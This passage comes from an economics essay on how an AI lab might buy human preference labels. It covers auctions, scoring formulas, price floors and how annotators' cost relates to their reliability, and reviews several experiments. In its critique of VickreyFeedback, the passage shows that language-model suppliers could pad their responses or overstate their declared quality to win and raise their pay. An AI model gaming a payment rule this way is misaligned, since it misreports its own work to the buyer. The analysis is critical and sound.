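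Lopomo and colleagues developed the idea for government contracts, in a model where the buyer cannot write quality into the contract. They show that the buyer loses nothing by ignoring suppliers' reports of their quality. A careful and a careless annotator with the same cost would gain equally from any offer, so the careless one would copy the careful one's report. The auction can therefore reveal only the annotators' costs, and v(c) contains everything the lab can infer from those costs.

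Suppose annotators' costs are spread evenly between $0 and $1 per label, and reliability rises with cost according to

η = 0.5 + 0.4c

The cheapest annotators have a reliability of 0.5 and the most expensive 0.9. With n bidders, the lowest cost averages 1/(n + 1), and the second-lowest, which sets the pay in a second-price auction, averages 2/(n + 1). A lab that instead picks one annotator at random has to offer $1.00 to be sure that person accepts.

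| How the lab picks the annotator | Expected cost | Expected reliability | Expected pay per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $0.50 | 0.70 | $1.00 |
| Cheapest of two | $0.33 | 0.63 | $0.67 |
| Cheapest of nine | $0.10 | 0.54 | $0.20 |

More competition lowers quality, but it also lowers the price. To see which effect wins, let V be the dollar value of a label from a fully reliable annotator, and suppose a label's value is proportional to reliability, so that v(c) = V(0.5 + 0.4c). The lab's expected gain per label is then

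0.5V + (0.4V − 2)/(n + 1)

If V is below $5, the term in brackets is negative and rises toward zero as bidders join, so the lab benefits from competition. If V is above $5, every extra bidder makes the lab worse off. At V = $10, the lab gains $6.00 from choosing a bidder at random, $5.67 from the cheaper of two bidders and $5.20 from the cheapest of nine.

Competition starts to reduce the joint gain of the lab and the annotators at a lower V than it reduces the lab's profit. Pay only moves money between them, so their joint gain is the label's value minus the annotator's cost. This gain falls with each new bidder once V exceeds $2.50. Between $2.50 and $5, the lab still profits from competition, but only because annotators' pay falls by more than the labels' value does. Lopomo and colleagues prove more generally that if value rises steeply enough with cost among the cheapest suppliers, adding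 bidders to a standard auction eventually reduces the total gain.

Assuming that value is proportional to reliability may overvalue cheap labels. On close comparisons, statistical information grows roughly with the square of reliability, η, so the lab would need about 1.7 labels from the cheapest of nine annotators to learn as much as from one label by a randomly chosen annotator.

The result reverses if skilled annotators are cheaper. With η = 0.9 − 0.4c, a random annotator still has an expected reliability of 0.70, but the cheapest of nine has 0.86, and the lab still pays only $0.20. A plain price auction would then be hard to beat. If cost and reliability are unrelated, competition lowers the price without affecting quality. Price floors, lotteries and other ways to soften price competition are worth considering only if v(c) rises with c over at least part of its range.

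### Experiments that vary pay

Nobody appears to have measured the correlation between annotators' costs and their reliability for preference labels. The nearest evidence comes from other online tasks, and much of it concerns a different question.

A lab's payroll records would not settle whether cheap annotators are less reliable, because good work can lead to higher pay. For *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), researchers hired two groups of four annotators at $15 an hour. One group worked quickly and with good agreement, so after a few weeks the researchers raised its rate to $18. In the later records, the better-paid group would also be the one that did better work, even though it had been willing to do that work for $15.

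Randomly varying the pay avoids this problem but creates another, because a higher rate may both attract different people and make the same people try harder. Early studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mostly found that paying more did not make answers more accurate, according to a 2017 review, *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*. In a later experiment on Prolific, *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, participants earned between $7.25 and $14.50 an hour for a half-hour task. Better-paid participants were less likely to drop out and performed more accurately. But since pay also changed who finished, the greater accuracy may not mean that anyone worked harder.

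Where a buyer recruits annotators may matter more than what it pays them. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, found that participants on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks and follow instructions than those on Mechanical Turk. In *From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing in Cognitive Research*, researchers could not get adequate data from Mechanical Turk even when workers there rated the pay as more than fair.

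*Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (Herbst, 2026) reports the experiment that most cleanly separates who accepts an offer from how hard they try. Herbst recruited 3,030 people on Prolific to type sentences for five minutes. Everyone received $1 for taking part. A control group also earned three cents for each correct sentence. The rest could choose between that piece rate and a fixed payment, which Herbst set at random between $0.10 and $1.75, equivalent to $1.20 to $21 an hour. After people had chosen, but before they started typing, he unexpectedly raised the payment to the maximum for some of those who had accepted a lower fixed amount.

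This produced groups who all worked for $21 an hour but had shown that they would accept different amounts. Herbst valued their output at three cents per correct sentence:

| Hourly offer accepted | Output per hour when paid $21 |
|---|---|
| $1.20 to $3.00 | $4.62 |
| $3.60 to $9.60 | $6.04 |
| $10.80 to $21.00 | $6.56 |

People who would work for less produced less, even after Herbst controlled for demographics and work experience. The surprise raise had no detectable effect on output, so in this setting a higher hourly offer attracted more productive workers but did not make them work harder. Choosing a fixed payment over the piece rate did reduce a worker's effort, lowering output by about 9% of the average.

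The link was too weak to make the cheap workers a bad buy. Workers in the lowest group produced 70% as much as those in the highest, but had agreed to work for less than 28% of the pay. A buyer who can throw away wrong sentences and hire more hours would do well to hire them. This works less well for a lab buying preference labels, because the lab can't identify the careless labels and has to train on them with the rest.

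Herbst's measure also combines speed with accuracy. Participants finished about 22 sentences on average and got 19.5 of them right, so the gaps between groups could come from slow typing, careless typing or both. The distinction matters for preference labels because a slow but careful annotator on hourly pay costs the lab more per label without making the labels less reliable.

The correlation might also be weaker for labels because an annotator's alternative, such as restaurant work or freelance translation, may pay no more to someone who is good at comparing chatbot answers. In Herbst's study, the alternative rewarded the skill being measured. Anyone who turned down the fixed payment still got three cents per correct sentence. Slow or inaccurate typists could expect to earn little that way, so they had good reason to accept a low fixed offer.

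In a field experiment by Guiteras and Jack in rural Malawi, workers who held out for higher pay were less productive, as Hassairi (2016) reports in *Effort, Wage Premia, and Reservation Wages*. Guiteras and Jack suggested that the men who held out had better opportunities elsewhere, in work that used different skills.

Hassairi's own experiment found the opposite, on a task closer to preference labelling. Over six days, about 1,800 Mechanical Turk workers tagged images in sets of five and marked whether each was suitable for a general audience. Pay ranged from $0.05 to $0.50 a set, and each worker's rate changed at random every day. Hassairi measured each worker's cost as the lowest rate they had worked for, and counted how many of the five judgements matched the researchers' own.

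Workers averaged 4.5 correct judgements out of five. In Hassairi's preferred model, doubling a worker's lowest accepted rate was associated with about 0.11 more correct judgements per set, and doubling the current rate with about 0.03 more. The model accounts for the maximum score of five, so the differences in actual scores would be smaller. Even if the 0.11 is taken at face value, a worker who costs twice as much is only about two percentage points more accurate.

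This result is fragile. It disappears when Hassairi uses only each worker's first set, and in some of the models that don't adjust for the ceiling at five. The measure of cost is also poor. Someone who came once, on a day when the rate was $0.50, has a recorded cost of $0.50 even if they would have worked for $0.05. People who came back on several days had more chances to record a low rate, so the measure partly reflects how often someone returned.

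### An online market for programmers

We can learn little about experts from experiments on short tasks. Krasnokutskaya, Song and Tang (2017), in *The Role of Quality in Internet Service Markets*, studied skilled freelancers who set their own prices in an online market for computer programming. Their main sample covers 24,116 graphics projects posted by American buyers, with 128,580 bids from around the world. Buyers could read about the bidders and look at examples of their work, and could choose any of them.

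Buyers passed over the lowest bid 72% of the time, and when they did, they paid on average 56% more than that bid. Reputation scores can't explain this, because nearly all established sellers averaged close to 9.8 out of 10. Buyers were evidently responding to some sign of quality that was missing from the data.

Krasnokutskaya and colleagues recovered this hidden quality by comparing established sellers in pairs. If two sellers from the same region, with similar reputation scores, ask the same price against the same kind of competition, the one who wins more often must offer something buyers value. These comparisons sorted the sellers within each group into two or three quality levels. The average buyer would pay an extra amount equal to about 50% of a project's value to get a seller from the highest level instead of the lowest. The researchers then estimated the sellers' costs from their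 bids, using a model of how much profit each seller would try to add.

High-quality sellers had higher costs than medium-quality ones, as adverse selection would require. But low-quality sellers often had costs similar to those of high-quality ones, perhaps because weaker programmers take longer to do the same job. If annotators resemble these programmers, v(c) is not a straight line. Low-cost annotators would be mostly average and high-cost ones a mix of the best and the worst, so a high price would be poor evidence of care.

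High-quality American sellers tended to have higher costs than foreign sellers of the same rank, but buyers valued the top Eastern European sellers more than the top North American ones, by roughly 10% to 25% of a project's value. In this market, it would have been a mistake for a lab to recruit only in the United States on the assumption that expensive annotators are better.

Quality and cost are both inferred here. Quality means whatever made buyers choose a seller, which could include prompt replies as well as good code, and the cost estimates depend on how accurate the model of bidding is. Buyers of software can also inspect a seller's earlier work in a way that buyers of preference labels cannot. If customers avoid bad programmers, even those with low costs may struggle to make a living, whereas a careless annotator can go unnoticed for weeks.

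For routine work on a single platform, the best guess from Herbst and Hassairi's experiments is that annotators' costs and reliability have a modest positive correlation. There is no good basis for a guess about specialists or about a pool that spans several countries.

### A pilot for preference labels

A lab could measure the correlation between annotators' costs and reliability by combining Herbst's random offers with hidden quality checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues used such checks when they tested gold questions on Prolific, but they offered every annotator the same terms, so their experiment could not show whether those who would have worked for less were also less careful.

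The lab would recruit people from one country and one field, and pay each $1 for joining. It would then offer each person a batch of 100 comparisons at a randomly chosen rate of either $0.60 or $1.50 a label, which is $12 or $30 an hour at three minutes per comparison. People who declined would keep the dollar and leave. Before the others started, the lab would raise the pay to $1.50 for half of those who had accepted $0.60.

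Two comparisons then separate the effects. Among people who accepted $0.60, any difference between those who got the raise to $1.50 and those who didn't is the effect of pay on effort. Any difference between those who got the raise and those who were offered $1.50 from the start comes from who accepted, since both groups earn the same amount.

Each batch would contain about 30 gold questions, ranging from obvious to fairly hard, and 20 comparisons that appear twice. These are too few to judge individuals precisely, but the lab only needs averages for each group. Suppose 20% of people accept the low offer and have an average reliability of 0.60, while 75% accept the high offer and have an average of 0.70. Anyone who would take $0.60 would also take $1.50, so the second group contains the same kinds of people as the first. The remaining 55% must therefore have an average reliability of

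(0.75 × 0.70 − 0.20 × 0.60) / 0.55 ≈ 0.74

The lab would now have two points on the curve it needs, a reliability of 0.60 for people whose cost is below $0.60 and 0.74 for those whose cost is between $0.60 and $1.50. More levels of pay would add points and might reveal a bend like the one in the programming market.

If reliability varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, the lab needs about 90 annotators in each of the three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in average reliability. At the acceptance rates above, it would have to make about 1,000 offers. The study would cost around $33,000 in total, a fifteenth of the $500,000 vendor contract Lambert describes. The lab could also keep the ordinary labels for training.

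Annotators who copy a chatbot could make cheap annotators look the most reliable. Copying takes little effort, so they can accept the low offer, and they will tend to pass both the gold questions and the repeats. To guard against this, the lab should give the same comparisons to several people and apply the method of Zhang and colleagues, which gives credit only for agreement that a chatbot's answers don't predict.

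## Auctions that score price and quality together

If careful annotators cost more, an auction that ranks people by price alone tends to hire careless ones. A lab that can measure reliability, even roughly, can include it in the scoring. In a scoring auction, the buyer publishes a formula that combines price and quality, and the highest-scoring offer wins. By 2003, 38 American states used a method called "A+B bidding" for large roadworks where time was critical, according to *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008). Each contractor offers a price and a completion time, and the state adds a charge for every day the work would delay drivers.

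The theory of scoring auctions grew out of contracts like these, and nobody appears to have tested it on human preference labels. A lab could adapt it as follows:

1. The lab publishes an award formula, such as the dollar value of a label minus its price.
2. Applicants label a test batch containing gold questions and repeated comparisons, and the lab estimates each person's reliability, η.
3. Each applicant submits a sealed price per label.
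4. The lab puts both numbers into the formula and hires the applicant with the highest score.

The second step works differently for labels than for roadworks. The state can check whether a contractor finished in the promised 90 days, but an annotator's promise to be 90% reliable means little, so the lab has to supply the quality part of the offer itself.

Two ways of setting the pay are common. In a first-score auction, the winner gets the price she asked for, so she will ask for more than her cost, by an amount that depends on her guesses about her rivals. In a second-score auction, the lab raises the winner's pay until her score falls to the runner-up's. This is the scoring version of Vickrey's second-price rule, and the best strategy is again to ask for one's true cost.

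### What a more reliable label is worth

To use the formula, the lab needs an exchange rate between reliability and money. Suppose a share p of people would prefer the first response, and the lab collects n labels from annotators with reliability η. On average, a share q = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2) of those labels will favour the first response. The lab can therefore estimate p by reversing the formula:

estimate of p = 1/2 + (observed share − 1/2)/η

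Dividing by η also magnifies the random error in the observed share. That share has a variance of q(1 − q)/n, so the estimate has a variance of q(1 − q)/(nη²). When the comparison is close, q is near 1/2 and q(1 − q) is near 1/4, which gives

variance ≈ 1/(4nη²)

If η halves, the lab needs four times as many labels for the same precision. One label at η = 0.9 is worth 0.81/0.36 = 2.25 labels at η = 0.6. This ratio is higher on clearer comparisons, rising to about 2.8 if people split 80 to 20 and 4.6 if they split 95 to 5. Squaring η is therefore a cautious way to reward reliability.

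Suppose a fully reliable label is worth $4 to the lab, so that any label is worth $4η², and three annotators apply.

| Annotator | η | Cost per label | Value per label | Score if she or he asks for cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 0.9 | $2.00 | $3.24 | $1.24 |
| Farid | 0.7 | $1.20 | $1.96 | $0.76 |
| Grace | 0.6 | $0.80 | $1.44 | $0.64 |

Elena wins, and in a second-score auction the lab pays her $2.48, the price that lowers her score to Farid's $0.76. The lab therefore gains $0.76 on each label. If the lab had hired the lowest bidder instead, Grace would have won at Farid's price of $1.20, and the lab would have gained only $0.24 per label.

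Labs and vendors often use a qualification test instead, then hire on price among those who pass. With a pass mark of 0.7, Grace drops out and Farid underbids Elena. The lab pays him her price of $2.00 for labels worth $1.96, losing $0.04 on each. With a pass mark of 0.9, Elena has no competitor. Asker and Cantillon prove more generally that when suppliers can choose their quality, a buyer always does better with a scoring auction based on its true preferences than with minimum standards and a price auction. A supplier earns nothing extra for exceeding a minimum standard.

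Researchers have also compared scoring auctions with "beauty contests", in which the buyer cares about quality but does not publish how it will weigh it. They found that with sealed bids and second-price payment, the buyer does better by publishing the formula, because suppliers who have to guess what the buyer wants sometimes offer the wrong thing. In an open auction with many rounds, the buyer does equally well with either method, because suppliers can keep revising their offers.

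### Value minus price, or price per unit of information

Subtracting price from value is one possible scoring formula. *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (Feffer, 2024) lists two others that buyers use, dividing the price by the quality and discounting the price by an amount that grows with quality. The choice of formula can change the winner. One of Elena's labels contains as much information as 0.81 fully reliable labels, and one of Grace's contains as much as 0.36. If each annotator bids their cost and the lab divides price by information, Grace wins at $2.22 per fully reliable label's worth of information, ahead of Farid at $2.45 and Elena at $2.47.

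Whether Grace is the better choice depends on what limits the lab. Under the ratio formula with second-score payment, she gets $0.88 a label, so $1,000 would buy 1,134 of her labels, which contain as much information as 408 fully reliable ones. The same $1,000 would buy 403 of Elena's labels at $2.48 each, equivalent to 327 fully reliable ones. The ratio formula makes sense if money is the only constraint and Grace has unlimited time.

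But the lab also has to pay to generate the responses, check some of the answers and process the file. If this overhead exceeds $0.16 per label, Elena's information becomes cheaper than Grace's. Lambert's account of vendor contracts also suggests that time is often scarcer than money, because the comparisons have to come from a model that is still in training. If the lab will collect 10,000 labels this week whoever wins, it should maximise value minus price.

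The formula also affects how hard it is to bid. In a first-score auction, suppliers need some idea of what their rivals will offer. Feffer shows that, depending on the formula, they need to know either just two summary facts about their rivals' costs or the whole distribution. Freelance annotators can't hire consultants to find this out, as construction firms can. That is a good reason to prefer second-score payment for labels, because an annotator's best bid is then their own cost, whatever others bid.

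### Why a buyer may reward quality less than it is worth

So far, each annotator's reliability has been fixed. If annotators can choose how carefully to work, and the lab can hold them to that choice, the lab can gain by publishing a scoring formula that undervalues quality. Yeon-Koo Che showed this in 1993 for suppliers who differ in a single private trait, the cost of providing extra quality. *Procurement when price and quality matter* (Asker and Cantillon, 2010) summarises and extends his result.

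Let x = η² be the information in a label, still worth $4x to the lab. Suppose supplying x costs an annotator ax², where a is private and low for people who find careful work easy. The cost rises faster as reliability approaches 1. Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model of preference annotators, where raising reliability from 0.95 to 0.96 takes more effort than raising it from 0.94 to 0.95.

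The lab announces the score wx − price and chooses the weight w. An annotator gets the highest score for a given profit by setting x = w/(2a), and the best score she can offer without losing money is w²/(4a). If Hana has a = 2.5 and Ivan has a = 4, Hana wins, and the lab pays her the price that makes her score equal Ivan's best.

| Per label | Full weight, w = 4 | Reduced weight, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
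| Hana's reliability, η | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Value to the lab | $3.20 | $2.40 |
| Hana's cost | $1.60 | $0.90 |
| Her pay | $2.20 | $1.24 |
| Her information rent | $0.60 | $0.34 |
| The lab's gain | $1.00 | $1.16 |

Hana's only advantage over Ivan is that care costs her less. When the formula pays for less care, that advantage is worth less and she keeps a smaller rent. Her rent equals (w²/4)(1/2.5 − 1/4), so cutting the weight w by a quarter cuts the rent by 44%. The total gain to Hana and the lab falls only from $1.60 to $1.50, because the extra care she no longer provides was worth little more than it cost her.

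Reducing the weight may not benefit the lab. If Ivan were as good as Hana, competition would already have removed her rent, and the reduction would cost the lab $0.10 a label. If each of them is equally likely to have either cost, the lab gains $1.15 on average at full weight and $1.20 at the best weight, which is about 3.3. That $0.05 improvement is small, and a lab that misjudges the distribution of costs could easily lose it.

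A single weight is a simplification. Che's formula leaves the lowest-cost supplier's quality unchanged and reduces everyone else's, so a low-cost supplier has less to gain by pretending to have high costs. The size of the reduction does not depend on the number of bidders.

The strategy also requires the lab to stick to its published formula. After the auction, Hana could take a little more care at a cost of about $3 per unit of information, and the lab values each unit at $4, so both would gain from changing the contract. If annotators expect this, they will no longer bid as the lab intended when it set the formula. The law usually requires public buyers to follow their published rules. Asker and Cantillon suggest that a private buyer could sign a contract with the bidders beforehand and have an outside auditor enforce it, or rely on its reputation if it buys repeatedly. Labs do buy repeatedly,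 but vendors and annotators see so little of how labs choose that they might not notice a broken promise.

A similar result holds when annotators can't change their quality. Bhat, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *An Optimal Bidimensional Multi-Armed Bandit Auction for Multi-unit Procurement*, had crowd labelling in mind when they derived the best auction for a buyer who knows each worker's quality but not their costs or how much work they can take on. The buyer should rank workers by the value of their work minus a "virtual cost":

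c + F(c)/f(c)

F(c) is the share of workers whose cost is below c, and f(c) is the density of workers at cost c. The second term accounts for the extra pay the buyer must give lower-cost workers in order to hire someone at cost c. If costs are spread evenly upward from zero, the second term equals c, so the buyer counts every cost twice. This ranks workers the same way as counting cost once and quality at half its value.

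### Costs that losing bidders also pay

Che assumed that only the winner bears the cost of quality. But annotators bear some costs before the winner is chosen, such as learning a subject, studying the instructions or taking an unpaid test.

Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2024), in *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design*, analyse auctions in which suppliers must make part of their investment in quality before they know who has won. If the buyer treats all suppliers alike, a scoring auction is still best, but the number of bidders now matters because each supplier invests less when more rivals make it less likely to win and recover the investment. The best scoring formula may also reward quality more or less steeply than Che's, depending on whether suppliers' private information is mainly about the investment or about the cost of doing the work.

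Open competition may not be worth this duplicated effort. If suppliers' costs are fairly predictable, the buyer does better to choose one supplier in advance and have only that supplier prepare. Andreyanov and colleagues also consider limiting the number of suppliers, then holding the best auction that treats those admitted equally. Under a fairly mild assumption, the buyer should admit either one supplier or all of them. For labels, this suggests that a lab should either pay for the tests itself or keep them short, since a demanding test wastes far more effort with thousands of applicants than with three construction firms.

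### Annotators who differ in more than one way

Real annotators differ in reading speed, expertise and the hourly pay they would accept. Asker and Cantillon show that all of these can collapse into one number, which they call a pseudotype. It is the highest score that a supplier could offer without making a loss:

pseudotype = maximum over quality of (value of that quality in the formula − cost of providing it)

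Suppose Hana's time is expensive, so each label costs her $0.60 before she takes any care over it, while Ivan has no fixed cost. At full weight, her best score drops from $1.60 to $1.00, the same as Ivan's. She would supply labels worth $3.20 each at a cost of $2.20, and he would supply labels worth $2.00 each at a cost of $1.00. They tie in the auction, and the lab has no reason to prefer either. Once each bidder is represented by a single number, the standard results for ordinary auctions apply.

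The reduction to one number works only if the scoring formula subtracts price from a measure of quality, so it fails for price-per-quality ratios. Each supplier's costs must also be unrelated to the others', unless each supplier's best bid doesn't depend on their rivals, as with second-score payment. Annotators' costs could easily be related, for example if confusing instructions slow everyone down. Branco examined one form of related costs in *The design of multidimensional auctions* (1997) and found that the buyer then needs to choose a supplier by auction and afterwards bargain with that supplier over quality.

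Several private traits also make it harder to say how a lab should weight quality. If the lab lowers the weight from 4 to 3, Hana's best score falls to $0.30 and Ivan's to $0.56, so the change now makes Ivan the winner rather than just reducing Hana's rent. In their 2010 paper, Asker and Cantillon let each supplier have a high or low fixed cost and a high or low cost of extra quality, with any correlation between the two. They found no general rule that the buyer should give quality less weight than its true value to the buyer. The best procedure depends on the number of suppliers and on fine details of their costs, and simple auctions usually cannot reproduce it.

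They then calculated how much a buyer loses by using a scoring auction instead of the theoretically best procedure. The baseline is an efficient auction, which always picks the supplier who creates the most total value and can be run as a scoring auction with the buyer's true values. The "strategic surplus" is the extra amount that the best procedure would earn the buyer over this baseline. They tested 28 sets of assumptions about suppliers, each with two bidders and many gaps between high and low fixed costs. The best scoring auction captured more than two thirds of the strategic surplus on average. The averages for individual sets ranged from 60% to 98%, but the share fell to 13% in the worst single case.

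A buyer can get much of this gain without finding the best formula. When Asker and Cantillon valued quality at 95% of its true worth, the auction captured about 60% of the strategic surplus in cases where the change affected who won. Where it affected only the quality supplied, the result could be better or worse than using the true values.

Scoring auctions did worst when suppliers with high fixed costs had low costs of extra quality, and suppliers with low fixed costs had high ones. Expert annotators may fit this pattern. A lawyer's time is expensive even when she takes little care, but judging legal answers well adds little to her cost. Someone without legal training has a lower fixed cost, but judging those answers well adds much more to it. In the most extreme case, the scoring auction still captured 60% of the strategic surplus on average, so it improved on a formula with the buyer's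 true values, though by less than in other cases.

A buyer who negotiated with suppliers one at a time, and could not return to one after talks failed, did much worse than with the efficient auction. The buyer's average result was worse in 18 of the 19 main sets of assumptions. Allowing the buyer to return to an earlier supplier recovered much of the loss, so a lab that negotiates with vendors should keep talks open with at least two of them.

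Data from public contracts suggest that the choice of scoring formula matters less than whether quality counts at all. Nakabayashi and Hirose (2016), in *Structural Estimation of the Scoring Auction Model*, used bids for Japanese public construction projects to estimate firms' costs, then simulated other auction rules. The government had scored each bid by dividing its quality score by its price, and paid winners what they asked. Either switching to second-score payment or using a well-designed formula that subtracted price from quality would have improved the government's results by about 0.7%. Auctions on price alone, with a fixed quality standard, would have made them 1.0% to 8.7% worse, depending on the standard.

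At the lower end, a well-chosen pass mark is nearly as good as a scoring auction, so the example of Elena, Farid and Grace may overstate the usual advantage of scoring. The gap could be wider for labels than for public works, because annotators range from experts to people who label without reading, while firms bidding for public works have to meet engineering standards. A lab would also have to know where to set the pass mark, and the example shows how much it can lose by setting it badly.

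### When the lab can only estimate reliability

All these results assume that the buyer can see quality and write it into the contract. A lab has only an estimate of η from a test, which creates several problems.

An auction that scores annotators on measured reliability can reward luck. Suppose ten annotators all have reliability η = 0.7 and a cost of $1.20 per label, and each answers 40 gold questions. Their true accuracy is 85%, but some will score higher by chance, and the best scorer will appear, on average, to have a reliability of 0.86. The lab then values that person's labels at about $2.98 each instead of $1.96, and the second-score rule pays the winner about $1.54. The lab believes it gains $1.44 per label but gains only $0.42. If it had known that all ten were equally reliable, it would have paid $1.20 and gained $0.76.

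The winning annotator's test score tends to overstate their reliability more when there are more applicants, since the luckiest of a hundred is usually luckier than the luckiest of ten. The lab can correct for this by pulling each reliability estimate toward the pool's average, more strongly when the test is short. It can also use one set of questions to choose the winner and a fresh set to decide the pay.

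Annotators may also try to influence what the lab learns about them. *An Incentive Compatible Multi-Armed-Bandit Crowdsourcing Mechanism with Quality Assurance* (Jain, Gujar and colleagues, 2014) studies a buyer who needs binary labels of a guaranteed accuracy from workers with private costs and unknown quality. If the buyer knew every worker's quality, a generalised version of Vickrey's auction would make honest bids optimal. The auction no longer ensures this when the buyer learns quality along the way, because a worker's bid then affects how much work she gets, and therefore how much the buyer learns about her and her rivals.

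Earlier research on advertising auctions, which Jain and colleagues build on, shows that an auction without randomness can keep bids honest only if the buyer separates testing from hiring and ignores the bids during the test. A lab must therefore test expensive applicants as thoroughly as cheap ones, even if it will probably never hire them. Losses from testing and poor choices then grow at least in proportion to the number of tasks raised to the power of two thirds, so a job 1,000 times larger loses at least about 100 times as much. Randomised auctions can reduce these losses.

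Jain and colleagues' own method runs the test until it identifies a good enough group of workers, then uses a random adjustment to keep workers bidding honestly. It is one of the few purchasing mechanisms designed for labels, but it assumes that every question has a right answer and that workers' quality never changes. Bhat and colleagues also assume that quality never changes when they extend their auction to unknown quality. Preference questions often have no right answer, and annotators can change how carefully they read.

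The most serious problem is that a scoring auction pays more for a high test score, which gives people more reason to fake one. Suppose Grace normally works at η = 0.6, but takes great care during the test and appears to have η = 0.9. She asks for her usual cost of $0.80 and easily beats Elena. Second-score payment gives her $2.00 per label, but her labels are worth $1.44 once she returns to her normal habits, so the lab loses $0.56 on each. Hiring her in a price-only auction would have earned it $0.24 per label.

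An annotator who copies a strong chatbot would do even better. He can pass almost every gold question, so the lab estimates his reliability at close to 1, and each label takes him only a few seconds. With a cost of $0.05, his score is $3.95. He wins and receives $2.76 per label, more than Elena would have been paid for reading the responses. To prevent quality from collapsing after the award, the lab would have to keep hiding checks among the ordinary comparisons and tie part of the pay to the results.

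### VickreyFeedback

Zhang and Duan (2024), in *VickreyFeedback*, use an auction in preference training to buy the responses that a judge compares, not the human labels. Four language models receive the same instruction. Each submits a response and a declared quality, and the auction keeps the two best responses as a training pair. Zhang and Duan assume that a response's quality is proportional to its length, so the declared quality is the number of tokens (short pieces of text). The auction pays both winners for the length of the second-longest response.

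Length is a poor measure of quality because it rewards padding. Zhang and Duan suggest it for buyers who have no other way to check quality, but those buyers would be paying for word count.

They also claim that declaring quality truthfully is each supplier's best strategy, as in a Vickrey auction, but the payment rule doesn't support this. Suppose the four responses are 400, 300, 200 and 100 tokens long. The auction selects the first two and pays each supplier for 300 tokens. If the second supplier pads its response to 390 tokens, it is paid for 390, so its own declaration sets its pay. Vickrey's rule produces honest bids because a winner's own bid never sets its payment. The third supplier also gains by padding to 350 tokens, since it then wins and is paid for 350 instead of nothing.

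Basing the pay on the third-longest response would stop the runner-up from setting its own price, but suppliers could still reach the top two by exaggerating their quality. In an ordinary Vickrey auction, a buyer who bids too high risks overpaying, and a seller who asks too little risks working at a loss. VickreyFeedback pays the suppliers who declare the highest quality without requiring them to report their costs, and the only deterrent to exaggeration is the cost of producing extra tokens, which may be tiny.

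The experiments do not test any of this, because no supplier took part in an auction. Zhang and Duan simulated the outcome with UltraFeedback, a dataset of nearly 64,000 instructions with four responses each. They assumed honest declarations and used GPT-4's ratings, rather than length, as the declared quality. For the simulated auction, they paired each instruction's highest-rated response with the second-highest, and for the comparison dataset, they paired it with one of the other three at random. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset using DPO, and GPT-4o judged the results.

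With a quarter of the data, the model trained on auction pairs beat the untrained model more often than the model trained on ordinary pairs did. With more data, the model trained on ordinary pairs did better. Zhang and Duan closed this gap by giving pairs up to 1.5 times as much weight in training when the two responses differed more in quality. On the full dataset, the adjusted model was about even with the other two trained models, with win rates of 0.49 and 0.50 against them.

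The claim of lower cost is also limited. An auction pair costs more on average than an ordinary pair, because better responses tend to be longer. With a budget of about 15 million tokens, the auction data gave better results than ordinary data, but this advantage faded as the budget grew. Zhang and Duan measured cost by counting the tokens in the selected responses, not by applying their payment rule. Suppliers would also have to write the losing responses without pay, and would probably raise their prices to cover them.

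The auction pairs contained few poor responses and more responses from strong models such as GPT-4. Zhang and Duan think the auction data fell behind on larger datasets because of this lack of variety, since a model trained on few bad answers learns less about what to avoid. A lab that scored annotators one by one could lose variety in a similar way, because value minus price doesn't reward an annotator for noticing things that the others miss.

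## Price floors and lotteries when quality cannot be checked

A scoring auction works only if the lab can measure reliability and annotators can't easily fake the result. Otherwise, the lab can still decide how hard to push down the price, which affects who does the work. Economists have worked out how a buyer should make this choice for contracts in general, but nobody appears to have tried their answer on preference labels.

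### When to give up on competition

In the earlier example where reliability rose steadily with cost, competition hurt a lab that valued a fully reliable label at $10. The lab did best by offering $1.00, which every annotator would accept, and choosing one of them at random.

Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, studied this problem for buyers whose suppliers know their own quality. They worked out when the buyer should hold an auction and when it should instead make take-it-or-leave-it offers to suppliers one at a time until one accepts. If cheap suppliers are of low enough quality, the best offer is one that any supplier would take. The buyer then hires the first supplier it approaches, which amounts to a lottery if the order is random.

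Few groups of annotators are likely to be that simple. Reliability might rise steeply with cost among the cheapest applicants, because the very cheapest click at random and those who cost slightly more read before choosing, and then level off. A lab would then want to stop the cheapest applicants from undercutting everyone else, but keep some competition among the rest. Manelli and Vincent (2003) proved in *Duality in Procurement Design* that combinations of auctions and fixed offers are best in some settings. Lopomo and colleagues later found a single auction format that handles many of these intermediate cases.

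### The lowball lottery auction

The lowball lottery auction is a sealed-bid second-price auction with a published floor price, below which nobody may bid. It can also have a maximum price. If several suppliers bid the floor price, the buyer picks one at random and pays that supplier the floor price. Some Medicare auctions and some Japanese public auctions have floor prices.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla, whose costs are $0.80, $1.20 and $2.00 a label, face a floor of $1.50. Ada and Ben both bid $1.50 and Carla bids $2.00. The lab tosses a coin between Ada and Ben and pays the winner $1.50. Without the floor, Ada would always win and earn $1.20. If her reliability is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.9, as before, the extra $0.30 gives the lab an even chance of hiring a much better annotator. A floor of $1.00 would change nothing, because only Ada's cost is below it and she would still win at Ben's price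 of $1.20.

Whatever the others bid, each annotator's best bid is their own cost, or the floor if their cost is lower. Carla's cost is above the floor, so she faces the usual second-price incentives. She could enter the draw by bidding $1.50, but she would lose $0.50 a label if she won. Ada would profit at any price the auction can produce, so she does best to bid the floor, the lowest bid allowed, which gives her the best chance of winning. Bidding more can't raise her pay, because her rivals' bids determine it if she wins alone.

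The buyer could pay winners their own bids instead. Lopomo and colleagues show that with a suitable minimum bid, this auction hires the same suppliers for the same expected pay. But the minimum has to change with the number of bidders, and suppliers again have to consider their rivals when they bid.

### Why the lab can't simply ask who is careful

A coin toss between Ada and Ben seems wasteful if Ben knows that he is careful. If everyone has the same cost, a lab can make two offers that give careful people more of the work and leave careless people no reason to lie. Suppose that cost is $1.00 a label. The lab offers people who say they are careful a 60% chance of work at $1.50 a label, and everyone else a 50% chance at $1.60. Both offers give an expected profit of $0.30 a label, so a careless annotator gains nothing by lying.

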